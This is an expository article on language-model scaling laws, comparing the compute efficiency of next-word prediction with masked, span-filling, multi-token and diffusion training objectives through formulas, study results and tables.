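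The choice of formula also affects how well a scaling law predicts loss outside the fitted range. In the Chinchilla formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the network. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines Chinchilla's exponents with the 2020 study's idea that the effects of size and data depend on each other. On one large collection of runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as within it. With a sparser set of runs to fit, its error far outside the range was about six times that of the new formula.

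Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting* that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can each change a study's conclusions, including the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Weng's (2026) review, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, also discusses how tricky the fitting is in practice, and treats laws for plentiful data separately from laws for scarce data. The broad finding that loss falls smoothly with scale is much more reliable than any particular value of $E$ or an exponent.

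### When the text runs out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new. A developer who runs out of text can repeat it, but a second reading teaches the model less than the first. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues extended the formula to allow for this, using a large set of controlled experiments. They replaced the number of tokens with an effective number, $D'$. If $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, then

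$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

The constant $R^{*}$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. For example, if $R^{*} = 15$ and the training text has $U = 100$ billion unique tokens, four passes are worth about 372 billion new tokens, close to the 400 billion they would be worth if repetition lost no value. Sixteen passes are worth about 1,050 billion instead of 1,600 billion. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out that the total can't exceed $(1 + R^{*})U$, or 1,600 billion in this example, however many times the model reads the text. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding computer code to the training text could roughly double how far developers could scale.

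Repetition can also do harm. A large network that reads the same text many times starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, note that the Chinchilla formula can't represent this. Nor does it behave sensibly with very little text. For 1,000 tokens, its data term alone is 59, although a model that guessed evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8. Bryant and Liu propose

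$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}} + \frac{cN^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, $T$ is the number of examples seen in training and $D$ is the number of unique ones. As $h$ grows, the loss approaches $L_0$ instead of rising without limit. The last part of $h$ gets larger as the network grows, so a network that is too big for its data does worse.

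How much a developer can gain from compute alone then depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues held the text fixed and assumed unlimited compute. With standard methods, more passes over the text and more parameters eventually made the model overfit. They prevented this by strengthening weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, to 30 times its usual level. Loss then fell steadily as a power law in the number of parameters. The same increase in size could improve or worsen the model depending on weight decay, which most scaling studies do not vary.

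### Where the exponents come from

For years researchers could measure the exponents but not explain them. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents the first theory that predicts how fast loss falls with the amount of data for modern language models trained on real text. The theory uses two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding context gets longer.

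A simplified calculation shows how these two properties could determine a scaling exponent. Suppose the correlation between tokens $n$ places apart falls in proportion to $1/n$. Random noise in a sample of $D$ tokens falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D}$, so detecting correlations twice as far away takes four times as much text. Suppose also that, with a context of $n$ tokens, the avoidable loss (the part that longer context could still remove) is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Four times the text then doubles the usable context, which multiplies the avoidable loss by $1/\sqrt{2}$. Since $4^{-0.25}$ equals $1/\sqrt{2}$, the scaling exponent is 0.25.

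Cagnetta and colleagues measured the two properties directly, so their formula had no constants to adjust. Its predictions closely matched the results of training GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both datasets are much smaller and more uniform than the web text used to train leading models, so the theory still needs to be tested at that scale.

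If the theory holds, the benefit of more data depends partly on the structure of language, and a good network is one that can use that structure. This gives some support to the view that scale works only with suitable data. It gives weaker support to next-word prediction in particular. The theory is framed in terms of uncertainty about the next token, but the same correlations are in the text whatever training objective a developer chooses.

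*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, by Yizhou Liu, looks for the origin of scaling laws in the network instead. A language model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. This adds a loss proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the network's width. Errors from the layers also partly average out, so a deeper network has a smaller error. If width and depth increase in the same proportion, the number of parameters $N$ grows as $m^3$, so a loss proportional to $1/m$ falls as $N^{-1/3}$. The exponent of 1/3 is close to the size exponents of 0.34 and 0.35 in the two Chinchilla fits. The two theories may be compatible, since one explains an exponent for data and the other an exponent for size.

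### From loss to task scores

A precise forecast of the loss is of limited use if nobody knows what the model will be able to do. The usual approach has two stages, first predicting the loss (or the probability of correct answers) from compute and then predicting the task score from that. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors build up over the two stages and that it is better to go straight from compute to the score. They ran 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they found that the share of correct answers $Q$ roughly follows

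$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

On multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted $Q$ so that guessing counts as zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and a model gets 5% of a test right, each tenfold increase in compute roughly halves the left-hand side, and successive increases raise the score to 22%, 47%, 69% and 83%. The gains are largest in the middle, so a smooth law can still produce a period of rapid improvement.

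Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to runs with up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 tests, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, but 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also cite OpenAI, which forecast GPT-4's performance on programming problems from models with as little as a thousandth of its compute, though results on individual problems could get worse as models grew.

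These forecasts work best once a model has begun to learn a task. The Apple team fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method therefore can't predict when a skill will first appear, which is the hard part of the dispute over emergent abilities. Their training text was 15% code and 10% mathematics, and a model trained on a different mix would need new curves. Even so, the results are good evidence that task scores are related to scale and regular enough to forecast.

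### What happens when the objective never changes

Scaling studies have varied size, text, compute, network shape and, by including LSTMs, the type of network. But every language model in the studies by Kaplan and Hoffmann learned by next-word prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues define $E$ as the lowest possible loss for predicting the next token. Weng describes scaling laws as essentially about how to divide compute between model size and data. A developer who has already chosen next-word prediction can use them to estimate the gain from more scale.

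Scaling-law studies hold the training objective fixed, so they can't rank scale against next-word prediction. A farmer who grows one variety of wheat with increasing amounts of fertiliser learns how well that variety responds, but not whether another would have grown as well. Similarly, loss depends strongly on scale and only weakly on the network's shape, but this doesn't mean that it depends only weakly on the objective. A smooth power law isn't evidence for next-word prediction either, since researchers have found similar laws for diffusion language models and for images and video.

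The formulas do make clear what a comparison of training objectives would have to measure. In the corrected fit, when a developer divides compute in the best way, the avoidable loss falls as $C^{-0.178}$, or by about a third for each tenfold increase in compute. If another objective left 10% more avoidable loss at every budget, it would always need about 1.7 times as much compute to match next-word prediction, and a developer could make up the difference with scale.

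A smaller exponent would be harder to detect. Suppose the alternative's avoidable loss fell as $C^{-0.155}$, and the two methods were equally good at some small budget. After compute grew ten-thousandfold, the alternative would need more than three times as much compute as next-word prediction to reach the same loss. But Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants also give an exponent of 0.155 for next-word prediction. An error in fitting one curve therefore produced almost the same gap as this hypothetical difference between two objectives.

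## Other training objectives on the same text

Besides predicting the next word, a network can learn from plain text by filling in hidden words or by predicting several future words at once. Several teams have compared these objectives on the same text with roughly equal compute. They found that next-word prediction best prepares a model to continue a prompt, while filling in hidden words often works better if the model is then trained further on labelled examples.

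### How the objectives differ

A next-word predictor attends only to earlier tokens. If each word in "The ship left the harbour before the storm arrived" is one token, the model can use "The ship left the" but not "storm" when it predicts "harbour". It learns to predict every token in this way, so each one provides a training signal.

Google introduced BERT in 2018 and trained it by masked-word prediction. The training program hid about 15% of the tokens, producing sentences such as "The ship left the ___ before the storm arrived". Only the hidden words counted towards the loss, because the network could already see the words on both sides of the gap. BERT is an encoder, which gives one output for each token it reads, so it has no natural way to write an answer longer than its input.

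T5, a Google model from 2019, learned by filling in missing spans of text. The training program removes short runs of tokens and leaves a numbered marker in each gap. The input might be "The ship (1) before the storm (2)", and the correct output would be "(1) left the harbour (2) arrived". T5's encoder reads the input in both directions, and its decoder writes the missing text from left to right. The decoder therefore also predicts next words, but only those that belong in the gaps.

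Prefix training is a compromise between two-way attention and next-word prediction. The program splits a passage at a random point, and the network reads the first part with two-way attention and predicts the rest word by word. Only the second part counts towards the loss.

In multi-token prediction, the network predicts several future tokens from each position. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave one shared network $K$ separate output layers. With four of them, the network reads "The ship" and predicts "left", "the", "harbour" and "before" at once. The loss adds up the errors of all the output layers:

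$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x_{t+k} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

With $K = 1$, this is the ordinary next-word loss. Multi-token prediction therefore extends next-word prediction rather than replacing it.

These objectives provide very different numbers of training signals for the same amount of computation. The 626-token sequences that Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained on in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* can serve as an example.

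| Objective | What the network can see | Predictions per 626 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | Earlier tokens | 626 |
| Prefix training | The whole prefix and earlier tokens | 313 on average |
| Masked-word prediction with 15% hidden | Both sides of each gap | About 94 |
| Span filling | Both sides of each gap and the output so far | 114, including markers |
| Four-token prediction | Earlier tokens | About 2,500 |

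Making more predictions on the same text doesn't teach a model proportionally more. A model trained to predict the next four tokens from each position predicts nearly every token four times, and predicting a token from the text on both sides teaches it something different from predicting that token from the earlier text alone.

### A ranking that changed after fine-tuning

In the T5 paper, Raffel and colleagues compared networks and objectives by fine-tuning models on one task at a time. Wang and colleagues report that in this setting an encoder–decoder beat a decoder alone, and that T5 and several other studies found that masked training prepared models better than next-word training did. But these experiments used models far smaller than GPT-3, and by 2022 many developers wanted models that could attempt a task from a prompt.

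Wang and colleagues therefore tested both uses at a larger scale, with three kinds of network. In a one-way decoder, like GPT-3, each token can draw only on earlier tokens. A prefix decoder applies two-way attention to its input and then generates one token at a time. An encoder–decoder, like T5, has separate parts for processing the input and generating the output. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder–decoder had 11 billion, but each token passes through only about half of the larger network, so the compute was similar.

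Each model processed 168 billion tokens from the same collection of web text. The next-word model got a training signal from all of them, but the span-filling models got one from only about 30 billion.

They then fine-tuned each model on 13 billion tokens of prompts and answers covering many tasks, and tested it mostly on other tasks. One set of tests came from the research group EleutherAI and used prompts modelled on those OpenAI had tuned for GPT-3. The other came from the developers of T0, a fine-tuned version of T5, and used many prompts per task, written by a range of contributors. Guessing gives about 33% on the EleutherAI tests and 42% on the T0 tests.

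| Network | Objective | EleutherAI, before fine-tuning | EleutherAI, after | T0 tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way decoder | Next-word | 42.4 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Prefix decoder | Prefix | 42.2 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Encoder–decoder | Prefix | 39.6 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| One-way decoder | Span filling | 37.8 | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Prefix decoder | Span filling | 37.7 | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder–decoder | Span filling | 34.6 | 51.3 | 60.6 |

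(The scores before fine-tuning are from halfway through pretraining, the latest point at which all six have one.)

Before fine-tuning, the next-word decoder scored highest and the span-filling encoder–decoder scored lowest. After fine-tuning, the span-filling encoder–decoder scored highest on both sets of tests, beating the next-word decoder by less than one point on the EleutherAI tests but by more than nine on the T0 tests.

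The compute multiple varies just as much. On the T0 tests, the span-filling encoder–decoder scored 53.7 after 42 billion tokens of pretraining, higher than the next-word decoder scored after 168 billion. By that measure, next-word prediction needed more than four times as much pretraining compute. On the EleutherAI tests, both models scored 49.0 after 84 billion tokens, so the multiple was about 1.

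### Why the ranking flipped

In a test without fine-tuning, the model continues a prompt or judges how probable a given continuation is. The next-word decoder was trained to do this on every token of its training text. A span-filling model was trained to write a marker followed by a few missing words, so it may do badly partly because the format is unfamiliar. Fine-tuning teaches all the models to answer prompts. Among models pretrained on 84 billion tokens, it raised the span-filling encoder–decoder's EleutherAI score by 14.4 points and the next-word decoder's by 6.6.

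Once a model has learned the format, its score depends more on how well it processes the prompt. Two-way attention should help, since the end of a question often changes the meaning of its beginning.

The one-way decoder trained on span filling did worse than the one trained on next-word prediction on both sets of tests, even after fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues switched a next-word decoder pretrained on 219 billion tokens to two-way attention only for fine-tuning, its T0 score was 52.0, compared with 52.1 without the switch. When they instead replaced the last 51 billion tokens of next-word training with span filling and two-way attention, the score rose to 54.9. This change made no difference to the average on the EleutherAI tests. The gain seems to come from using two-way attention during pretraining, at least for the kinds of task in the T0 tests.

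The same experiments suggest that much of what a network learns is common to both objectives. A prefix decoder already trained on span filling needed 105 billion tokens of next-word training to match the loss of a decoder trained only on next-word prediction for 168 billion. A decoder already trained on next-word prediction learned span filling 3.3 times as fast as a network starting from scratch. Next-word prediction was the more useful preparation, perhaps because it had supplied more than five times as many training signals. The way to get both kinds of model with the least compute was to train on next-word prediction first and then convert a copy, which took about 1.3 times as much compute as training a single model.

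### Models that read but don't write

Many applications, such as matching search queries with documents or filtering spam, don't require a model to generate text. Encoders like BERT are still popular for this work, and two studies from 2025 compared objectives for training them.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly on 100 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each one on 12 datasets, with six learning rates and five random seeds, so careless tuning is an unlikely explanation for the results. These are the average scores for the largest models, with 40% of tokens hidden in masked training:

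| Task | Next-word prediction | Masked-word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 82.7 | 88.2 |
| Labelling names in a text | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 44.5 | 70.3 |
| Retrieving documents | 78.7 | 80.0 |

The objective made no difference to labelling names, which often depends on nearby words. The gap in finding answers was very large, but the comparison disadvantaged the next-word models. The researchers fine-tuned every model with two-way attention for at most 1,000 steps, so the next-word models had only that long to adapt to using later words as well as earlier ones. Most of the gap also comes from one dataset, ReCoRD, on which the next-word model scored 4.9 and the masked model 56.0. On SQuAD, a standard test of finding answers in Wikipedia articles, the scores were 70.5 and 79.9.

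Models trained on next-word prediction learned faster at first. After 2,000 training steps, or about 5 billion tokens, the 610-million-parameter next-word model scored 47.8 on retrieval and the masked model scored 30.6. By the end of training, the masked model led 79.6 to 76.2. Combining the two objectives worked best for a fixed training budget. Models that spent the first quarter of training on next-word prediction and the rest on masked words reliably beat models trained only on masked words.

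Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, made an even closer comparison with far more text. Their Ettin models come in pairs of the same size, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens of the same data with almost the same recipe. One model in each pair learns to predict the next word, using one-way attention, and the other learns to fill in masked words, using two-way attention. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, while the next-word model with 400 million scored 88.2. On this task, the objective and attention together mattered more than a difference in size of over two to one.

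The two studies had different results on whether masked training lets a next-word model catch up with a masked one. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave a next-word model and a masked model about 52 billion more tokens of masked training. The former next-word model then did better than the masked model on classification and equally well on retrieval. Weller and colleagues also gave their next-word models masked training, usually on 50 billion tokens, but these models still did worse than the original encoders. At 400 million parameters, the converted model scored 41.4 on retrieval and the encoder scored 42.2. The extra training hardly improved results on MNLI.

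Weller and colleagues suggest that the results of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues favoured next-word prediction because they used relatively little text, and models learn more from limited text when trained on next-word prediction. The share of training spent on each objective may also matter. The additional masked training was about a third of the total in their study, but only around 2.5% for an Ettin model trained on 2 trillion tokens.

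Mixing objectives has also worked on much smaller collections of text. In BabyLM, a competition to train models on no more than about 100 million words, Charpentier and Samuel (2024) trained one network on both next-word and masked-word prediction, and it did better than networks trained on either alone. A second objective can help a model learn more from the same text when text is scarce, but a result at this scale is weak evidence about models trained on trillions of tokens.

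### Predicting several tokens at once

Supporters of multi-token prediction hope it will make models rely less on shallow local cues. The path-finding puzzle exposes this weakness, and predicting several tokens ahead sometimes helped there. Gloeckle and colleagues report that their models with 13 billion parameters solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two tests of programming, than comparable next-word models. The benefit grew with model size. Training took no longer, and models that predicted four tokens could generate text up to three times as fast.

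*KORMo* (2025), a paper about an open Korean–English model, reports the opposite result for a small network. Its researchers trained two versions of a 1.33-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens of English web text. The next-word version averaged 43.4 on nine measures, and the multi-token version averaged 41.4. The researchers used a form of multi-token prediction from DeepSeek-V3, so the two studies didn't test exactly the same method.

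That average understates the gap. Two of the nine measures come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the multi-token version did better on both. On the other seven, next-word prediction averaged 48.2 and the multi-token version 43.5. Next-word prediction was 16 points ahead on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The multi-token version's other wins included OpenBookQA, by 27.6 to 23.0, but guessing gives 25 on that test, so neither model did much better than chance.

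*KORMo* suggests that its model was too small, and its training text too limited, for the harder objective. This fits Gloeckle and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit more. If both are right, the compute multiple between these objectives changes with scale, enough to reverse which one is more efficient. A small experiment would then lead a developer to reject an objective that might have helped a larger model.

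### Small changes to the next-word loss

Researchers can also keep next-word prediction but change how the loss scores each guess. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on several models. The largest was a mixture of experts with 20 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for any token.

One of the altered losses takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to the correct token and multiplies the usual adjustment to the parameters by

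$$w(p) = p^{\,1-(1-p)^{\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ makes the weight 1 everywhere, which gives the standard loss. With $\beta = -0.25$, a correct token with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 1.14, which pushes the model towards more confident predictions. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same token gets a weight of 0.82, and the model spreads its probability more widely.

Other versions keep this weight unchanged and treat wrong tokens differently. One adds a small penalty for wrong tokens outside the model's 100 most likely guesses. Another gives a small reward to wrong tokens within the top 100, so that plausible alternatives keep some probability.

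The table shows scores on the MMLU exam questions for the largest model at two points in pretraining.

| Loss | 125 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.77 | 41.53 | 11.76 |
| More weight on the correct token ($\beta = -0.25$) | 28.19 | 41.67 | 13.48 |
| Less weight on the correct token ($\beta = 0.5$) | 27.33 | 40.78 | 13.45 |
| Penalty for unlikely wrong tokens | 28.84 | 42.04 | 13.20 |
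| Reward for likely wrong tokens | 25.92 | 41.47 | 15.55 |

At 500 billion tokens, the best and worst training objectives are 1.3 points apart on MMLU, while four times as much text raised the scores by 12 to 16 points. MMLU has four options per question, so the early scores were close to guessing, but the average across all 19 tests that Wu and colleagues used shows the same pattern. The final averages are all between 49.8 and 50.3, and more text raised them by 11 to 13 points.

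The model trained with a penalty for unlikely wrong tokens finished 0.51 points higher on MMLU than the model trained with the standard loss. Between 375 and 500 billion tokens, the standard model gained about 1.7 points per 100 billion tokens. At that rate, it would need roughly 30 billion more tokens, or about 1.06 times the compute, to catch up. The difference may be noise, because each setting was trained only once.

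This experiment shows that the exact form of the next-word loss matters little over the range tested. It doesn't show that training objectives in general hardly matter, because it doesn't compare next-word prediction with a different kind of objective. The changes to the loss were mild, since all five versions still reward the model for predicting the next word, and with the two values of $\beta$, the weight on a correct token always stays between about 0.81 and 1.14. The amount of text, by contrast, rose fourfold, and so did compute, because the scores come from successive points in the same runs.

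Even small differences in pretraining may matter later. When Wu and colleagues then trained some of these models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, those pretrained with $\beta = -0.25$ did consistently better than those with $\beta = 0.5$ at the two smaller sizes they tested.

### Which abilities depend on the objective

Open-ended writing is the task that depends most on next-word prediction. Weller and colleagues gave their encoders up to 50 billion tokens of next-word training and compared them with models trained on next-word prediction throughout. At 68 million parameters, the two kinds scored about the same on a set of generative tests. At 1 billion, the converted encoders were more than six points behind. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, which need a written solution, the converted encoder got 18.9% and the next-word model 32.0%. The gap grew with model size, so in this case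 scale didn't compensate for starting with the wrong objective.

Next-word training matters much less for choosing between given answers. The same converted encoder scored 37.0 on a version of MMLU, while the next-word model scored 27.0. Even without conversion, the encoder with 400 million parameters beat the matching next-word model on the harder ARC science questions, by 35.6 to 33.6. A model trained on masked words can evidently learn a good deal, though it is worse at using that knowledge to write.

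Prompting falls between these cases. Scores before fine-tuning show that a base model needs training close to next-word prediction to respond well to a prompt. But T0, which was first trained to fill in missing spans of text, learned to follow prompts through fine-tuning and outperformed decoders about ten times its size on tasks it had not trained on. Next-word prediction was therefore important to GPT-3, which relied on prompts alone, but it isn't the only way to build a model that handles many tasks posed as text.

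These results count against the strongest claim for next-word prediction, that other objectives would do much worse at everything, and against the idea that an objective is only a fixed disadvantage that more compute removes. In experiments by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, as models grew from 210 million to 1 billion parameters, masked training's lead widened from 2.1 to 5.5 points in classification but narrowed from 3.0 to 1.3 in retrieval. The effect of scale on the gap between objectives seems to depend on the task.

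None of these comparisons comes close to the scale of the leading models. GPT-3 had 36 times as many parameters as the decoders of Wang and colleagues, and most of the other models here are smaller than those decoders. The studies also report task scores at too few model sizes to fit a scaling exponent for each objective, though researchers have fitted scaling curves for diffusion training.

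## Diffusion language models compared with next-word predictors

Researchers have compared diffusion language models with next-word predictors by training both on the same text at many levels of compute. When fresh text is plentiful, the most common kind of diffusion model needs roughly 3 to 18 times as much compute as a next-word predictor to reach the same loss, depending on the model's design and the scoring method. When text is scarce and training repeats it many times, diffusion models can perform better than next-word predictors.

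### How masked diffusion works

Diffusion began as a way to generate images. A network learns to remove noise from pictures, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. For text, the most common kind of noise is to hide tokens. One step of training goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a share $r$ at random between 0 and 1.
2. It hides each token with probability $r$ by putting a blank marker in its place.
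3. The network reads the remaining tokens on both sides and gives probabilities for every hidden token.
4. The program adds up the negative log-probabilities of the correct tokens and divides the sum by $r$.

The loss for one text is therefore

$$L = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})$$

In a text of 1,000 tokens, the program hides about 100 if $r$ is 0.1 and about 800 if $r$ is 0.8. Dividing by $r$ gives both cases equal weight, as if each had 1,000 hidden tokens.

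BERT's training hid only about 15% of the tokens, so BERT got no practice at filling in text that was mostly blank. A diffusion model trains on text with any fraction of the tokens hidden. To generate text, it starts with nothing but blanks, fills in a few tokens, and uses those to help predict the rest. The method's main attraction is that it can fill in several tokens at each step, while a next-word predictor has to produce them one at a time.

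### Prediction in random order

Masked diffusion amounts to next-word prediction with the words in a random order. A text of two tokens, "Los Angeles", is enough to show why. The program hides "Los" and leaves "Angeles" visible with probability $r(1-r)$. Dividing by $r$ leaves $1-r$, which averages ½ over all values of $r$. It hides both tokens with probability $r^2$, and dividing by $r$ leaves $r$, which also averages ½. The same holds for "Angeles", so the average loss is

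$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\log p(\text{Los}) - \log p(\text{Angeles} \mid \text{Los})\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\log p(\text{Angeles}) - \log p(\text{Los} \mid \text{Angeles})\right]$$

The first bracket is the loss for predicting the text left to right, and the second is the loss for predicting it right to left. A ten-token sentence has about 3.6 million possible orders, and a diffusion model trains on all of them at once.

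The chain rule implies that a perfect model would give a text the same probability whatever order it predicted the words in, but a real network doesn't. In an invented example, a network gives "Los" a probability of 0.01 and then "Angeles" 0.5, but in the other order it gives "Angeles" 0.002 and then "Los" 0.9. The text's probability is 0.005 in the first order and 0.0018 in the second, so the losses (the negative logarithms) are 5.30 and 6.32. The usual score for a diffusion model is the average of these losses, 5.81. But a model that generated the words in a random order would write "Los Angeles" with the average of the two probabilities, 0.0034, which is a loss of 5.68. Averaging the logarithms can never give a lower loss than averaging the probabilities first, so the usual score is an upper bound on the true loss.

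In practice, diffusion models usually write by filling in whichever token they are most confident about, rather than in a random order. If that token is "Los", the loss is 5.30. Researchers can calculate an exact loss by following the order the model would use, and can fairly compare it with a next-word predictor's.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* suggests two reasons why next-word predictors use compute more efficiently than diffusion models. A next-word predictor can specialise because it trains on the same left-to-right task at every step, whereas a diffusion model has to learn every order. It also gets a training signal from every token, while a diffusion model gets one only from the hidden tokens, which are half of the text on average.

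### The sixteenfold gap and its decline

*Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first scaling law for masked diffusion. It compared diffusion models with next-word predictors that used nearly identical transformers, the same tokenizer and the same 627 billion tokens of text. The comparison followed Chinchilla's fixed-budget method, with compute budgets from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP. As compute increased, loss fell at about the same rate for both objectives, but diffusion needed about 16 times as much compute to reach a given loss.

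The gap in usefulness was smaller. With equal compute, a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters beat TinyLlama, a next-word model of the same size, on four of eight tests. A next-word model that has learned that A is B also often can't answer a question that starts from B. Nie and colleagues report that even GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, has this weakness, but that their much smaller diffusion model overcame it.

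In October 2026, Wang and colleagues revisited the sixteenfold figure with ten designs and about 1,700 models over the same range of budgets. Their standard diffusion model needed 17.8 times the compute of next-word prediction when they scored it by the upper bound, and 12.8 times when they scored the same trained models exactly.

Researchers then tried block diffusion, which divides the text into short blocks. The model writes the blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only within each one. Some versions also had an encoder to read the finished text and a separate decoder to fill in the current block.

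| Tokens in a block | Multiple with one network | Multiple with encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text (2,048) | 12.8 | Not tested |
| 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A block of one token would be next-word prediction, because the only hidden token would be the next one and all the visible tokens would come before it. Smaller blocks therefore make diffusion more like the objective it was supposed to replace. Blocks of four account for the fall from 12.8 to 4.1, and the encoder and decoder account for the further fall to 3.0. Blocks produce their gain even though the single-network version processes each text twice, once intact and once with tokens hidden, which roughly halves the number of training steps it can complete with a given amount of compute. So the figure of 3.0 is better evidence for the value of left-to-right order than for the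 efficiency of diffusion.

Next-word models probably didn't gain an advantage from extra tuning in this comparison, since they received only 43 of the 1,741 training runs. Models with an encoder and decoder received 1,449, mostly to find the best way to divide the layers between the two parts. But all the designs used the same learning rate and batch size, so some might have done better with settings chosen for them.

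### Working out the compute multiple

Wang and colleagues fitted a power law to the best loss at each budget. For next-word prediction and for diffusion over the whole text, scored exactly, these are

$$L_{\text{next}} = 40.95\,C^{-0.0618}, \qquad L_{\text{diff}} = 57.87\,C^{-0.0659}$$

At $10^{20}$ FLOP, the losses are about 2.38 and 2.78. To find the multiple, one asks how much compute a next-word model needs to reach the diffusion model's loss:

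$$C = \left(\frac{40.95}{2.783}\right)^{1/0.0618} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about a thirteenth of $10^{20}$, in line with the published multiple of 12.8.

The gap of 0.40 in loss is nearly as large as the effect of all the extra compute in the study, where a 17-fold increase from the smallest budget to the largest lowered the next-word loss by 0.45. But the GPT-3 series alone spanned a far wider range of compute, so a developer limited to diffusion could in principle have closed the gap by using more compute.

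The two exponents, 0.0618 and 0.0659, are close, so over this range changing the objective mainly shifts the curve and hardly changes its slope. The compute multiple stayed between 12.4 and 15.1 at all five budgets. This is roughly what one would expect if scale drives progress and the objective only affects how much compute is needed to reach a given level of performance.

### Why the curves are unreliable at larger budgets

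When two losses follow power laws with exponents $\alpha_{\text{next}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{diff}}$, the multiple $k$ changes with compute as

$$k \propto C^{\,1 - \alpha_{\text{diff}}/\alpha_{\text{next}}}$$

Since diffusion has the slightly larger exponent, its disadvantage should shrink as compute grows. Taken literally, the two curves would meet somewhere between $10^{36}$ and $10^{37}$ FLOP, at a loss of about 0.22, which no model could get near on ordinary text.

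The formulas allow such a result because they have no minimum loss above zero, unlike the Chinchilla formula, which includes an unavoidable loss $E$. Wang and colleagues checked the effect of this omission by training a few models with $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The fitted curves had predicted losses about 1% too low for next-word prediction and for both diffusion designs they tried, as expected if the true curves flatten towards a minimum. The gap between objectives was almost exactly as predicted. For diffusion in blocks of 16 tokens with an encoder and decoder, the predicted gap was 0.257 and the measured gap was 0.262.

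Adding a floor can reverse the forecast, though. For that same design, the exponents without a floor are 0.0618 for next-word prediction and 0.0634 for diffusion. With a floor of 1.5, which fits the five budgets best, they become 0.147 and 0.131, so next-word prediction improves faster. A thousandfold increase in compute would then raise the multiple from 6.3 to about 13, instead of lowering it to about 5 as it would without a floor. Floors from 1.2 to 1.8 fit nearly as well, so these experiments can't settle whether diffusion's disadvantage grows or shrinks at the scale of leading models.

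### When a worse loss goes with better answers

The compute multiple is also smaller when measured by test scores instead of loss. At $10^{20}$ FLOP, Wang's next-word model averaged 44.5% on eight tests, and the whole-text diffusion model averaged 40.9%. The next-word model scored 40.5% with $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, so the diffusion model needed about three times as much compute to reach a similar score. This estimate is rough because small models score close to chance on several of the tests.

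*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of diffusion with next-word prediction. The first, masked diffusion, replaces tokens with blanks. The second, uniform-noise diffusion, replaces them with random tokens, so the network has to work out which tokens are wrong as well as what they should be, but it can also correct tokens it has already written. The third is a hybrid designed to generate text faster by reusing earlier calculations.

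The researchers measured the compute multiples at budgets of up to $10^{20}$ FLOP, using the upper bound on the loss. They then trained a model of each kind with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 200 times the largest of those budgets per model.

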